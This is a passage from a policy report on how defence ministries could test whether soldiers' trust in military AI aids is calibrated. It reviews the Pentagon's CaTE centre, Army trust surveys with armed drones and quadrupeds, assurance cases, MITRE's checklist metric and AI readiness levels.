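The evidence for this obstacle comes mostly from other fields. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises a 2019 workshop at Stanford University. Participants observed that an AI system's gains on a single measure may come from overfitting, meaning that developers have tuned it to the measure, and may overstate what it can do in the real world. The economist Susan Athey warned that improving a short-term measure can conflict with the desired long-term outcome. Since vendors have an obvious motive to inflate soldiers' trust, these points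 make it plausible that one would, but neither point is about defence contractors or documents a case.

Scoring both overreliance and underreliance removes much of a vendor's reward for simply making crews trust an aid more. A crew might accept 60 per cent of an aid's right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones, and a more persuasive display might raise both figures to 80 per cent. Underreliance, the share of right answers rejected, would fall from 40 to 20 per cent, and trust survey scores would probably improve. But overreliance, the share of wrong answers accepted, would rise from 60 to 80 per cent, so the vendor would gain nothing under a contract that set a limit on each.

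A vendor could still train crews to spot the AI mistakes used in the test, or make those mistakes so obvious that anyone would catch them. Testers therefore have to choose the cases themselves, keep them secret and replace them for each round of testing, which costs more than using a questionnaire.

### Why model scores do not fill the gap

Given these difficulties, a ministry might prefer to judge a system by its model's accuracy or its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, though a good score is a poor guide to performance in the field. These scores cost little to produce and are repeatable. They also provide half of what a calibration test needs, a measure of how well the system performs, and a bad enough score is reason to reject a system without asking any soldier about it.

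Testers of conventional equipment can measure a few points and estimate the rest. If they fly an aircraft at several speeds, they can assume it will behave similarly at the speeds in between, because the changes are mostly gradual and engineers know the exceptions, such as speeds near that of sound. The guidebook explains that this often fails for machine learning because a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output. Failures can occur anywhere in the range of conditions, not just at its edges, and in most cases no theory predicts where. As a result, standard test designs tend to make a system look more predictable than it is and to miss its worst behaviour.

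Suppose the fictional vehicle aid is right in 92 per cent of images taken from a height of 200 metres and 90 per cent of those taken from 400 metres. Interpolating between these figures gives an estimate of 91 per cent at 300 metres, but the true figure might be 60 per cent if developers trained the model on few images from that height.

The guidebook therefore calls for testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately. For the worst case, it suggests sequential red-teaming, in which testers use each result to choose their next attempt to make the system fail. This can reveal failures that an average hides, such as a type of vehicle that the model almost always gets wrong, but it cannot show that testers have found every failure. For some models, mathematical methods can put a limit on the worst possible error, but that limit applies to the model's output, not to what an operator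 does with it.

Test data are also difficult to choose. If the test images closely resemble the training images, a high score is weak evidence of how the model will perform in unfamiliar conditions. If they differ too much, the model may fail without the testers learning anything useful. Researchers are still working on ways to measure the right degree of similarity. The guidebook also says that measures of how well the data match the conditions of use are generally lacking, so testers will probably have to rely on expert judgement early in development.

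Language models and other generative AI pose an additional problem because people often use them for tasks that nobody trained them to do. The guidebook says testers may need to find out how such a model performs on its specified task and which other tasks it is reliable for. A commander could not tell from a high score for summarising reports whether to trust the same model to compare two plans.

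The Department of Defense's developmental testing office accepts that comprehensive testing and fixed configurations are unrealistic for AI. It expects testers to judge how far their results apply beyond the conditions they tested, and a score can only inform that judgement.

More realistic testing does not remove the problem. Defence programmes rate a technology's maturity on a scale of readiness levels, where level 7 means a prototype has worked in an operational environment. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) argues that an AI model could reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The levels also do not explicitly account for whether people trust the technology, so a programme could declare a component ready without knowing whether they do. These points come from reasoning about how the scale works, not from a count of systems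 that passed and then failed.

More direct evidence comes from Berger and colleagues, who found in 2026 that people rejected most of the correct advice that contradicted them. Because the fictional vehicle operators were given the same habits, they were right only about 78 per cent of the time with an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time. An aid that is right 99 per cent of the time would raise this only to 80 per cent, and a perfect aid would barely improve on that.

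The calculation assumes that operators do not accept more advice as the aid improves. In practice they might, and the team would then gain more, but the model's score doesn't measure whether they do. The datasets come from quite different tasks, so the exact figures should not transfer to a military crew, but they show how a large gain on a benchmark can become a small gain in use. Something similar may have happened in medicine. At the Stanford workshop, Mohsen Bayati said that many computer methods had not spread in healthcare despite promising publications, and that a major reason was the mismatch between good scores and real-world constraints.

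### Practical problems and problems of principle

Several of these obstacles are practical. A ministry can validate its scales on experienced soldiers, schedule missions in which crews are free to leave the system off, keep a test team after fielding and hide the test cases from the vendor. Updates are also a practical problem, as long as testers can detect which ones matter to crews. So is the shortage of soldiers, although few programmes are likely to find 135 soldiers for one measurement, let alone for each condition.

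More money would not remove the other obstacles. Testers cannot reproduce the danger of combat without putting people in real danger. They also cannot try every input that a learned model might meet, so they will always have to judge how far a result applies beyond the inputs they tested. Accuracy cannot stand in for trust, however precisely testers measure it, because it describes the model rather than the person using it.

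Setting the threshold is also a matter of principle, because experiments can estimate how many wrong answers crews will accept but not how many a ministry should tolerate. This does not justify going without a threshold, since officials already make a comparable judgement whenever they accept a hazard under MIL-STD-882, the safety standard. They could do the same for operator reliance once testers can give them an estimate narrower than 55 to 91 per cent.

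## What did the Pentagon's trust measurement centre produce?

The Pentagon founded a centre in 2023 to work out how to measure calibrated trust. By 2025 the centre had a guidebook on autonomous weapons and a large archive of data from soldiers, but no published measure that had passed a test. Army researchers had built a trust survey for the centre, but their own analysis made them doubt that the survey clearly measured trust.

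### Purpose and money

The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) began as a pilot. In August 2023, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on 'calibrated trust' in AI* reported that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute would coordinate it, with partners inside and outside the Pentagon, and that it would get about $20 million. Kimberly Sablon, who led the Pentagon's research on trusted AI and autonomy, said companies needed common standards, and she wanted researchers, testers and the officials who buy systems to develop them together.

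Sablon planned to collect qualitative data from table-top exercises first, then use it to design simulations. In her keynote slides, *Secure, Robust and Scalable AI/Autonomy* (Sablon, 2025), she also proposes deriving "trust and performance requirements" from prototypes, simulations and designs that involve soldiers. This was the most ambitious part of the plan, because no programme yet had a well-founded value for trust that it could set as a requirement.

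Carnegie Mellon University said CaTE would work with all the armed services and was the first such hub led by an organisation outside government. CaTE planned experiments in "live, virtual and constructive" environments. In military usage, "live" means real people using real equipment, "virtual" means real people using simulated equipment, and "constructive" means that both are simulated.

The centre had little time. The day before Sablon described it to DefenseScoop, the deputy defence secretary announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years.

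### The Army's six events

The Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory at the Army's Armaments Center did the Army's part of the work. Mezzacappa and colleagues report that the laboratory collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events. Mezzacappa (2025), in *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations*, dates these phases of the research to 2023 and 2024. The weapons were mainly small armed drones and four-legged robots that carry a gun.

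| Event | Soldiers | What they did | When they rated their trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Fought two battles as a wargame, with and without robots | After each scenario |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Watched and handled four drone systems | After each demonstration |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Operated a simulated armed drone and quadruped | After using them |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Trained on new systems and used them in mock battles | Before and after training, after platoon missions, after company missions |
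| Engineering integration event | 23 | Used a quadruped and AI planning tools in platoon exercises | Before and after training, after the exercises |
| Live-fire event | 18 with a drone, 6 with a quadruped | Dropped training rounds from the drone; practised shooting with the quadruped | Before and after training, after hands-on use |

The total of 114 is the sum of the groups, so it would count anyone who attended two events twice. (The conference's abstract of the study by Mezzacappa and colleagues gives "over 80". It leaves out the demonstration and the live-fire event, and the other four groups add up to 80.)

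In the table-top exercise, a retired general led 13 soldiers through an attack and the seizure of a foothold. They fought each battle three times, once without robots, once with machines projected for 2030, and once with machines projected for 2040. The 2030 set included four armed quadrupeds and five lethal drones, and the 2040 set had twice as many of each. The soldiers also discussed the machines in focus groups, which could show what worried them. But nobody saw a machine succeed or fail, so the exercise could not show whether anyone's trust was calibrated.

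The soldiers at the drone demonstration had a better basis for judgement. They already had extensive experience with autonomous systems, and over two days they took drones apart, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures. But they did not operate the drones on a mission. The researchers also cannot tell how much the event changed the soldiers' trust, because nobody measured it before the first demonstration.

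The force-on-force exercise gave the best record of how trust changes. It lasted three weeks, by day and by night, with simulated munitions. Eleven of the 18 soldiers were in a platoon that trained with a lethal drone and then used it, and they rated their trust at four points. Researchers spent a month with the soldiers, starting before their training. They attached audio recorders to the uniforms or packs of commanders and operators, clipped cameras to operators and filmed the wider action. Such recordings might show that an operator praised the drone in a questionnaire but then left it out of his plan.

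The virtual environment is the only event at which the researchers say they measured reliance as well as trust. They based its terrain and scenarios on those of the table-top exercise, and added difficulties and errors that had occurred there and in the force-on-force exercise. They also wanted to see how trust varied with a weapon's degree of autonomy. A simulation can record the right answer in every case, so this event could in principle yield rates of overreliance and underreliance, if soldiers were free to reject the weapon's output and that output was wrong often enough.

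Mezzacappa and colleagues published no such rates or trust scores from the six events in 2025. Their paper describes how they gathered the data, much of which they were still processing. Replicator's thousands of systems were due two years after its announcement. At that point, the Army's evidence on whether soldiers trusted such weapons appropriately was still mostly unanalysed recordings and questionnaires.

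### When the weapons broke

The live-fire event included the best experiment in the programme. The researchers divided 18 soldiers into three groups, and each group's drone performed with a different level of success. This came close to the validation test that Jian and colleagues had proposed in 1998. The exercise ended after all three drones broke.

The quadruped did no better. Six soldiers trained with it, and the researchers planned for it to fire live rounds at static targets. It malfunctioned, and only four soldiers zeroed the weapon (adjusted its sights so that it hits where it aims) and completed a round of practice.

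These failures left less data and made it harder to interpret. Suppose a soldier in the most successful group saw the drone hit nine targets out of ten and then fall apart. If she reported low trust, the researchers could not tell whether her score reflected the accuracy they had controlled or the drone's unplanned failure. The paper does not report how many drops each group completed or when each drone failed.

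The experiment would have been small even with sturdier drones. If the groups were equal, each had six soldiers. With groups of that size, researchers have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.8 standard deviations. That is larger than the difference McGrath and colleagues found between people who had read about a good self-driving car and those who had read about a bad one. Researchers could easily have missed a realistic difference in soldiers' trust.

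Mezzacappa and colleagues call the loss of all three drones "an important data point on Soldier trust". They are right that soldiers should care whether a weapon survives a day's use, but a broken airframe is poor evidence about whether the software can identify a target. If a survey combines the two in one score, engineers will not know whether to strengthen the drone or retrain the model. Anyone who measures trust on early prototypes will face this problem, so survey questions need to separate trust in the machine's durability from trust in its software.

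### AI or a "battle buddy"?

The laboratory planned to use standard trust questionnaires and to write new questions for soldiers who operate lethal autonomous weapons. It consulted a team at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, about the new questions. A cadet on an internship put the researchers in touch with a major and a sergeant first class, who both had wide experience of military schools. These advisers knew the work, but they were a narrow base for a new questionnaire. The paper does not describe a larger panel that rated or removed questions, like the experts who reviewed Schaefer's robot scale.

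The survey asks soldiers whether they would prefer an AI or a "battle buddy", the fellow soldier the Army pairs them with so that they look out for each other. It focuses on actions that could get people killed, including staying concealed, avoiding friendly fire, providing covering fire, watching a flank and carrying out an order to kill without close supervision. Soldiers answer on scales from 1 to 5, mark statements true or false, and briefly explain their choices in writing.

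An infantryman can picture these questions much more easily than "The system is reliable". They also resemble a choice a platoon leader may face, between sending a person or a robot to watch a flank. The written answers can reveal reasons that a numerical rating would not show, such as a worry that the robot's noise will give away the position.

The comparison is less useful as a measure of trust in the machine, because the answer also depends on the buddy. Suppose one soldier thinks the robot would spot 80 per cent of attackers on a flank and his buddy would spot 95 per cent. Another soldier thinks the robot would spot 60 per cent and her buddy 50. Only the second soldier prefers the robot to her buddy, although the first trusts the robot more than she does. A unit's preference for robots could also rise because its best soldiers had left.

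Testers could turn this weakness into a calibration test. They could have robots and soldiers watch the same flanks, count the attackers each spotted, and see whether soldiers preferred whichever spotted more. A soldier who chose the robot where it spotted fewer would be overtrusting it relative to a human lookout. The published study does not include this comparison.

### Four factors, one of them odd

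To see whether the questions measured one thing or several, the researchers ran a factor analysis on data from the force-on-force exercise, the integration event and the virtual environment. They used principal axis factoring, a version of the method that excludes variation unique to a single question.

They extracted four factors. The first concerned whether the device followed the mission plan and functioned properly, the second whether it was negligent or dangerous, and the third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust, but their loadings were negative. (A loading shows how strongly a question is associated with a factor. A negative loading means that people who agree more with the question score lower on the factor.)

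Mezzacappa and colleagues call the fourth factor "odd" and conclude that this version of the survey may not measure trust clearly. They suspect that some questions were confusing or "double-barrelled", meaning they asked about two things at once. An invented example is "The drone is accurate and easy to control". A soldier who finds it accurate but awkward to fly has no good answer, and two soldiers who both choose 3 may mean different things.

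The negative loadings may matter less than the researchers suggest. A factor fits the data equally well if all its signs are reversed, so if every question in the fourth factor loads negatively, it may be a trust factor with its signs reversed. The negative loadings would be puzzling if other questions loaded positively on the same factor, or if soldiers who agreed with the trust questions also tended to call the device dangerous. The paper does not print the loadings, so readers cannot check.

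More importantly, these trust questions did not group with the questions about functioning. Perhaps soldiers can believe that a drone works and still not want it flying over them with a grenade. If so, a contractor could improve the drone's performance without improving soldiers' trust in it. But the pattern might also come from the questions' wording or from chance.

The sample is too small and too mixed to decide between these explanations. The three events included 67 soldiers in total, fewer than in the Army's analysis of the Jian scale. Some soldiers rated their trust several times, and the paper does not report whether the analysis accounted for these repeated ratings.

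The soldiers also rated different systems, including a real drone, a quadruped, planning software and simulated weapons. If the soldiers at one event disliked their quadruped, their scores on all the danger questions would rise together. The analysis might then find a "danger" factor that reflected dislike of one robot rather than a general way of thinking about weapons. The researchers also adapted their methods to each device as they went along, so the events may not have been fully comparable.

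The analysis shows that this version of the survey is not ready for use in an acquisition test. It does not show that soldiers' trust is impossible to measure or that a civilian scale would have done better. The laboratory planned to include standard questionnaires as well, which may allow a direct comparison if the same soldiers answered both kinds, but it has not published such a comparison.

It would be more useful to check whether either kind of survey predicts the reliance that the researchers recorded in the virtual environment, though this could give only a rough answer. With 26 soldiers, a correlation of 0.4 between trust and reliance would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from just above zero to about 0.68, so the true relationship could be negligible or strong. The laboratory would probably need to repeat the simulation with several times as many soldiers, which would cost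 less than another live-fire event and would not damage any drones.

### The guidebook on autonomous weapons

CaTE's other main product was a guidebook. The Software Engineering Institute published it on 11 April 2025, according to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), a third-party research note. Andrew Mellinger, Tyler Brooks, Christopher Fairfax and Daniel Justice wrote it. The guidebook gives recommendations for developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning, and it covers both the system's trustworthiness and the operator's trust. It also covers verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it does what its users need).

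Such weapons are a sensible place to start, since a mistake can kill people and the operator may have little time to step in. But this focus leaves out much of what ministries buy. A team testing software that summarises intelligence reports, for example, would have to work out for itself which recommendations apply.

A companion note, *CaTE Guidebook provides recommendations on discussing, designing, and integrating trust* (2026), quotes CaTE's definition of calibrated trust as a process that aims at an ideal state, in which a person places "an appropriate amount of trust in machine intelligence based on its strengths and weaknesses". The reference to strengths and weaknesses is useful because it implies that a person's trust in a system should differ between, say, open terrain and forest. Defining calibration as a process also supports measuring it repeatedly, as the Army did in its exercises.

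But a tester cannot use this definition to pass or fail a system, because it does not specify how much trust is appropriate or how to determine that.

According to the note, the guidebook draws on "emerging practices, frameworks, metrics, measures, formats, and tools". The note also lists two companion guides, one on designing systems that work in teams with people and one on testing human-systems integration. Judging by its title, the second covers the same subject as the human-systems framework from CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office.

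These descriptions do not specify what evidence of operator trust a programme should collect, and they include no trust scale or acceptance threshold. They are second-hand and brief, so the guidebook itself could contain either. A threshold based on the Army's data from soldiers is very unlikely, because the Army researchers were still processing those data in the year the guidebook came out.

Later guidance from CaTE's sponsor, the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, also suggests that the problem remained unsolved. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) described measures of how people and autonomous systems work together as neither comprehensive nor mature. If CaTE had produced a tested measure of calibrated trust by then, the office would have had good reason to recommend it.

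### Funding and later results

CaTE's funding was never secure for long. Sablon told DefenseScoop in 2023 that the Pentagon would fund the pilot through fiscal year 2024, which ended in September 2024, and that she hoped to sustain it in the 2025 budget. Her undated slides, which may predate 2025, describe the Pentagon as setting up CaTE and other projects and expanding them "as funding allows". The slides divide CaTE into the centre at the Software Engineering Institute and an academic centre for testing autonomous systems.

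Mezzacappa and colleagues, the Army researchers, wrote in 2025 that future CaTE funding would support the full interpretation of their data. It is unclear whether that money arrived, or whether CaTE is still operating in 2026. No later analysis of the soldiers' data appears to be public. Nor do any comparable CaTE studies from the Navy, the Air Force or the Marine Corps, although the centre was meant to work with every service. Some results may be in documents the services have not released. The Army held its table-top focus groups in a classified space and had to screen the transcripts for sensitive information.

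The Pentagon has meanwhile kept looking for ways to test people and AI together. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, asked companies in March 2026 for a system to test new AI models as they come out. The unit wanted to know whether people working with AI do better than people or AI alone, and what counts as a good score. The article mentions workload, usability and mission performance, but not operator trust or CaTE.

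## Can evidence about the system replace a measure of trust?

Without a tested measure of operators' trust, a ministry could instead gather evidence that a system deserves trust. This evidence can be enough to show that the system is safe, if it would be safe even with a crew that accepted everything it told them. It cannot show that an advisory system is useful, because a crew may ignore good advice.

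Three proposals start from evidence about the system: assurance cases, a checklist-based metric from MITRE (a non-profit that does research for the US government), and AI readiness levels. To apply any of them, a tester also needs evidence about operators. None of the proposals includes results from a real military system.

The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends building up evidence of trustworthiness from repeated tests of a system and its parts. CaTE's guidebook covers trustworthiness as well as trust.

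### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use in a stated environment. It starts with a claim, such as "The aid labels 90 per cent of vehicles correctly in open terrain". The evidence might be a test on 1,000 vehicles. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim, for example that the test covered the cameras, heights and seasons that crews will encounter. If all the test images came from summer, a reviewer could accept the result but reject the claim for winter.

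Safety and cybersecurity engineers routinely use assurance cases. According to Tate, standards bodies including ISO and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers prefer them for establishing that engineered systems are trustworthy. He wants the Pentagon to replace general talk of trust with a list of who needs confidence in which claim, how much they need, and what evidence should support it. Testers would then know what each test is for. Each decision would also have its own assurance case, since an official who lets a prototype onto a test range needs different evidence from one who sends it to a battalion.

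Some of the evidence can come from mathematical proof instead of trials. Slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, describe formal methods, which prove that certain kinds of software fault cannot occur and so make some tests unnecessary. These methods cannot prove how a crew will behave.

Assurance cases can also expose problems that no specialist checks for. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes security testers who look for familiar software weaknesses and a safety board that checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both may approve the robot, although a doctored image could make it manoeuvre dangerously. A single assurance case for the whole robot would need a claim about doctored images, and somebody would have to support it.

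Razin and Alexander note that testers often cannot gather evidence for every scenario an AI system might meet, so they use arguments to extend the evidence they have. This is unavoidable, but the argument is the weak point, because a fluent one can make thin evidence look stronger than it is.

### A framework for the Pentagon

Kapusta and colleagues work at CDAO (the Pentagon's AI office), MITRE and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory. Their framework starts with the same top-level claim for every system: within its defined scope, the system will achieve what its users intend, without unacceptable risks, for as long as it is in service.

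Developers first divide the overall claim into smaller claims and write an assurance plan that lists who will collect and review each piece of evidence. They then test the system, fix problems and test again until the reviewers accept the case. After fielding, they monitor the system, collect operators' feedback and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and when unexpected risks appear. This would partly solve the problem of test results going out of date, because the plan would list in advance what triggers a new test.

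The framework does not set a level of performance or risk, or prescribe how to assess either. Developers set the criteria that other people use to express their confidence in the system. Two companies could therefore set different standards for similar vehicle classifiers and both be accepted. This flexibility lets one framework cover logistics software and armed drones, but it means the ministry still has to supply the thresholds.

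The definition of success also depends on trust. Kapusta and colleagues call a system "assured" when the relevant people have sufficient confidence in the top-level claim and have accepted the case for it. The term therefore describes what people believe about the system. But officials have to record their acceptance, and others can inspect the evidence behind it.

Neither Tate nor Kapusta and colleagues present a completed assurance case for a military AI system. Tate's paper is an argument. Kapusta and colleagues describe their steps only at a high level, leave templates and examples to future work, and say programmes will need more detail before they can apply the process. Their argument rests largely on practice in other fields, and neither work compares projects that used assurance cases with projects that did not.

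### An assurance case for a vehicle classifier

The fictional aid that labels vehicles in drone footage shows how such a case would work. Crews watch the footage and pass hostile vehicles on to a unit that can fire at them. Suppose an official decides that crews using the aid may pass on at most ten of every 900 harmless vehicles. Because the aid labels vehicles poorly in forest, the case covers only open terrain.

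The claims below follow the three parts of Tate's definition of trustworthiness.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Used correctly, the aid labels 90 per cent of each kind of vehicle correctly | The test vehicles, cameras and heights match those in service | Its labels for 1,000 vehicles that testers have identified |
| Used correctly, it avoids harmful behaviour | It gives no labels over forest, and enemies cannot easily fool it | Flights over forest; attempts to deceive it with paint and decoys |
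| Crews will use it correctly | They compare each "hostile" label with the footage and reject the wrong ones | Still to be found |

Testers can support the first two claims without a crew. If 900 of the 1,000 vehicles are harmless, the aid will wrongly label 90 of them "hostile". Crews must reject at least 80 of those 90 labels to stay within the official's limit. In other words, their overreliance rate for wrong "hostile" labels can be no higher than about 11 per cent. If they accept 20 per cent, they will pass on 18 harmless vehicles and the whole case will fail, although the aid is exactly as accurate as before. (This assumes that crews never pass on a vehicle that the aid has labelled "not hostile".)

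The programme might offer training certificates as evidence for the third claim, but these show only that crews attended the course. Inspecting the display shows that crews can read the label, and a trust survey may show that they say they are wary of it. The case depends on the share of wrong labels that crews accept, and none of this evidence measures that share.

To measure the crews' overreliance rate, testers have to show them some wrong labels and count how many they reject. If every decision were independent, crews would have to reject 26 out of 26, or 40 out of 41, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below 11 per cent. Since one soldier's decisions tend to resemble each other, a real test would need more wrong labels.

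Engineers could remove the need for this test by improving the aid. If it mislabelled only 1 per cent of harmless vehicles, even a crew that accepted every label would pass on nine wrong labels out of 900, just within the limit. The official could then accept the safety claim without knowing how much the crew trusted the aid. But the claim that the aid helps crews find hostile vehicles would still depend on crews accepting its correct labels.

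A test with crews also needs an argument that its results will hold in deployment, because people who know they are being watched may be more careful than usual. Tate gives the example of medical AI systems that helped doctors identify cancers in controlled experiments. In clinical practice, the systems raised costs without improving detection, and some patients had worse outcomes. Researchers have attributed this to a "laboratory effect", in which people behave differently in an experiment. If crews rejected 40 of 41 wrong labels in a test, the tester would still have to explain why they would be as careful in the sixth week of a deployment.

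For some systems, nobody will be able to support the third claim. Tate describes a self-driving car that occasionally needs its driver to take decisive action after hours of boredom. He does not consider the car trustworthy, however good its sensors are, because people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs them. He adds that training and display changes cannot generally solve such problems after fielding. Developers should therefore test the claim about crews while they can still change the design.

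### MITRE's trustworthiness metric

Engineers do not yet agree on how to specify trustworthiness. The *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2025) from SERC, a systems engineering research centre, lists it among the properties that engineers need to formalise. In September 2025, Pomales and Charnetzki of MITRE proposed a metric for this purpose in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, which they prepared for the Pentagon's developmental testing office.

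The metric consists of checklists about how a programme is developing its system. The official in charge of testing completes them with the programme manager and technical specialists. They can do this several times but must finish before the programme settles its test strategy. This produces recommendations about what to test and how.

The worked example is a checklist for "derived requirements", the detailed requirements that a programme office produces from a general one. For instance, an army's general requirement to identify vehicles from a drone might lead to a detailed one about how the aid behaves when the camera is blurred. The checklist's 14 items include whether end users helped develop the requirements, whether the programme prioritised explainable models, and whether it specified activity logs. Others concern what the system does outside the model's safe limits and how users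 can correct the model or report problems.

The answers change the test plan. If the programme has defined the limits of the hardware, testers test up to those limits. Otherwise, they find the limits by testing until the hardware fails. If the programme has specified how to swap out a model for retraining, an AI specialist reviews the written procedure. If not, testers ask the developers to demonstrate the process by retraining the model and putting it back into service during live testing, and they note any risk to the mission.

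This would help a tester who is new to AI and reveal gaps early enough to fix them. Some items would also make reliance easier to measure. An activity log could record each label and the operator's response to it. With a clear account of what the aid does outside its limits, testers would know where to check whether crews notice that it has gone wrong.

However, the metric assesses what developers have done, not how well the system works. Two programmes could both answer "yes" to all 14 items even if one's aid is right 90 per cent of the time in forest and the other's 60 per cent. Good development practice probably makes a good system more likely, but Pomales and Charnetzki give no evidence of how much more likely. They call the metric quantitative but publish no formula for combining the answers and no score that a system should reach.

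The definition Pomales and Charnetzki quote is also a poor fit. It comes from a glossary by NIST, the US standards institute, where trustworthiness means how far an information system can preserve the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its information. An aid that kept its footage secret, unaltered and available could meet that definition and still mislabel 40 per cent of the vehicles in a forest. They also refer to NIST's much broader list of characteristics of trustworthy AI, and their checklist covers more than security. Testers could safely use the checklist without the definition, but an official who read that a system had scored well for "trustworthiness" might not know which meaning applied.

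Pomales and Charnetzki define trust separately, as a user's attitude based on perception and experience, but no item in the published checklist measures it. Involving users in writing the requirements may produce a better display, but it does not show that other users will know when to reject a label two years later.

The metric has no published test results. Pomales (2023) reported that the developmental testing office was looking for four or five programmes to try, at no extra charge, its emerging guidance on testing AI, partly to learn how a programme's development process could inform judgements of trustworthiness. In September 2025, Pomales and Charnetzki were still looking for partners to "further validate these recommendations through pilots". No results from these pilots appear to be public.

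A useful pilot would compare programmes' checklist answers with how their systems later performed in operational testing. Four programmes would be very few for this, because even if scores and test results were unrelated, there would be a one in 24 chance that both ranked the programmes in the same order.

### AI readiness levels

Technology readiness levels run from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the finished system has proved itself in operation. Browne, Pike and Bailey (2024), in *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments*, adapted this scale into an "AI Readiness Level". Browne, an Air Force test pilot, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, developed the idea further in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*. They use five criteria:

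- Alignment means that the system's behaviour fits the commander's goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement. A drone that searches for targets, for example, must respect no-strike zones.
- Justified confidence means that tests, including stress tests, show the system performing reliably and within acceptable risk.
- Governance covers oversight, legal compliance, control of model versions, and a means of shutting the system down.
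- Data readiness means that the training and test data suit the mission. A vision model trained only on summer images would rate poorly for winter.
- Human readiness covers operators' training, their procedures, the display, and how well their trust is calibrated.

A system must meet a minimum standard on every criterion to proceed. This is better than averaging the scores, which can hide a serious weakness. A system that scored 95 out of 100 on four criteria and 20 on human readiness would average 80, but it would fail if the minimum for each criterion were 70.

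Browne and Bailey do not set such minimums. They describe full readiness, the equivalent of level 9, as a satisfactory result on all five criteria, but do not define "satisfactory" or the eight levels below. They also let officials field a system that only partly meets a criterion if the need is urgent, as long as the officials know about the shortfall and try to reduce its effects. Programmes need some such exception, but without agreed minimums, one official could reject a system for a weakness that another would accept.

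This proposal gives operators more prominence than the other two. Browne and Bailey count an AI that works well alone but confuses its operators as a failure of justified confidence. As evidence of human readiness, they suggest training completion rates, surveys of whether operators understand the system's limits, and exercises that require operators to respond correctly. Only the exercises could show whether crews reject wrong labels, and Browne and Bailey do not specify how many errors to include or how many a crew should catch. A programme trying to pass this gate would therefore face the same measurement problem as one that did not use readiness levels.

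The problem might also arise late. Browne and Bailey acknowledge that operators often cannot become fully ready until they have the actual system or a realistic simulator, and that judging their readiness can be subjective.

In the 2025 paper, Browne and Bailey say that they demonstrate the framework's feasibility. They argue that suitable tools already exist for each criterion, including simulations, statistics on datasets and attempts to provoke misbehaviour, but they do not use the framework to assess a system. Browne and colleagues had applied the 2024 version to hypothetical systems and found that many with high technology readiness fell short on the AI criteria. That result illustrates how the two scales differ, but it cannot show how often real systems would fall short.

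The existence of tools also does not show that assessors would agree. The Pentagon could test this fairly cheaply by having two independent teams rate the same fielded system. If one team passed the system on human readiness and the other did not, the criterion would need a tighter definition before anyone used it in a contract.

### Would operators' trust follow from good evidence?

A programme manager might argue that operators' trust doesn't need to be measured separately, because operators will trust a well-tested system appropriately once they see the results. Similar views are common in defence. Tate quotes Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz, who wrote in 2020 that the ultimate goal of testing should be to build trust by giving commanders and operators relevant, understandable data. Kapusta and colleagues expect the documents their process produces to support users'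 confidence.

The argument is partly right. A crew might see 200 of the aid's labels in a month, while a test report could cover 10,000, including labels from terrain the crew has never visited. Nobody could calibrate their trust as well from experience alone. Good evidence can also reduce trust where a system is weak. Razin and Alexander make this point about transparency, meaning openness about how a system works and performs. They also report strong evidence that people who can predict how a system will change over time have better calibrated trust in its competence.

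But the evidence has to reach the operators, as the test warnings about Patriot did not.

Even information that reaches operators can fail to calibrate their trust. In the research that Razin and Alexander summarise, transparency and explanations added to operators' workload, could confuse them, and sometimes reduced trust in trustworthy systems. Some explanation methods use a simplified model of how the AI reaches its decisions. If that model is inaccurate, people may trust the system too much or too little.

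People may not study the explanations closely either. Razin and Alexander cite research in which users decided whether to trust an AI from a general impression of it, whereas many explanation methods assume that users will examine each explanation critically. Unless users are highly motivated to check, the presence of an explanation may reassure them. If the vehicle aid highlighted a turret whenever it labelled something "hostile", an operator could find this convincing even though friendly vehicles have turrets too.

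Even direct experience of failure does not always make people cautious. In the emergency experiments that Razin and Alexander cite, people followed robots they had already seen make potentially fatal mistakes.

Razin and Alexander do not report sample sizes or the size of these effects, so their summary shows that transparency can fail to calibrate trust, but not how often it would fail with trained crews. More recent findings by Berger and colleagues on explanations, and by Raees and Papangelis on displays of uncertainty, are no more encouraging.

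Tate considers an explanation useful if it improves operators' reliance or increases an official's confidence in a claim, and the best explanation for one purpose may not suit the other. An official deciding whether to field the vehicle aid needs its error rates for each label and type of terrain. A crew may get more from a warning when the drone crosses into forest.

Tate also rejects the idea that designers can build trust into a system as a manufacturer builds accuracy into a watch. Designers will often have to find out by trial and error, with users, which forms of transparency work. Testers could give the forest warning to half the crews and compare the two groups. If crews with the warning accept fewer wrong "hostile" labels and about as many correct ones, the programme should keep it. If they report more trust but accept just as many wrong labels, the warning has not improved their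 calibration.

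## Can testing operators and AI together close the gap?

Testing operators and AI together can close much of the gap, as long as the system behaves in service much as it did in the test. A joint test shows how well crews do a job with the system, which neither a trust survey nor a model's accuracy can show. Joint tests are less useful for AI agents that plan and act over many steps, because their behaviour can change while the software stays the same.

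### The operator as part of the system

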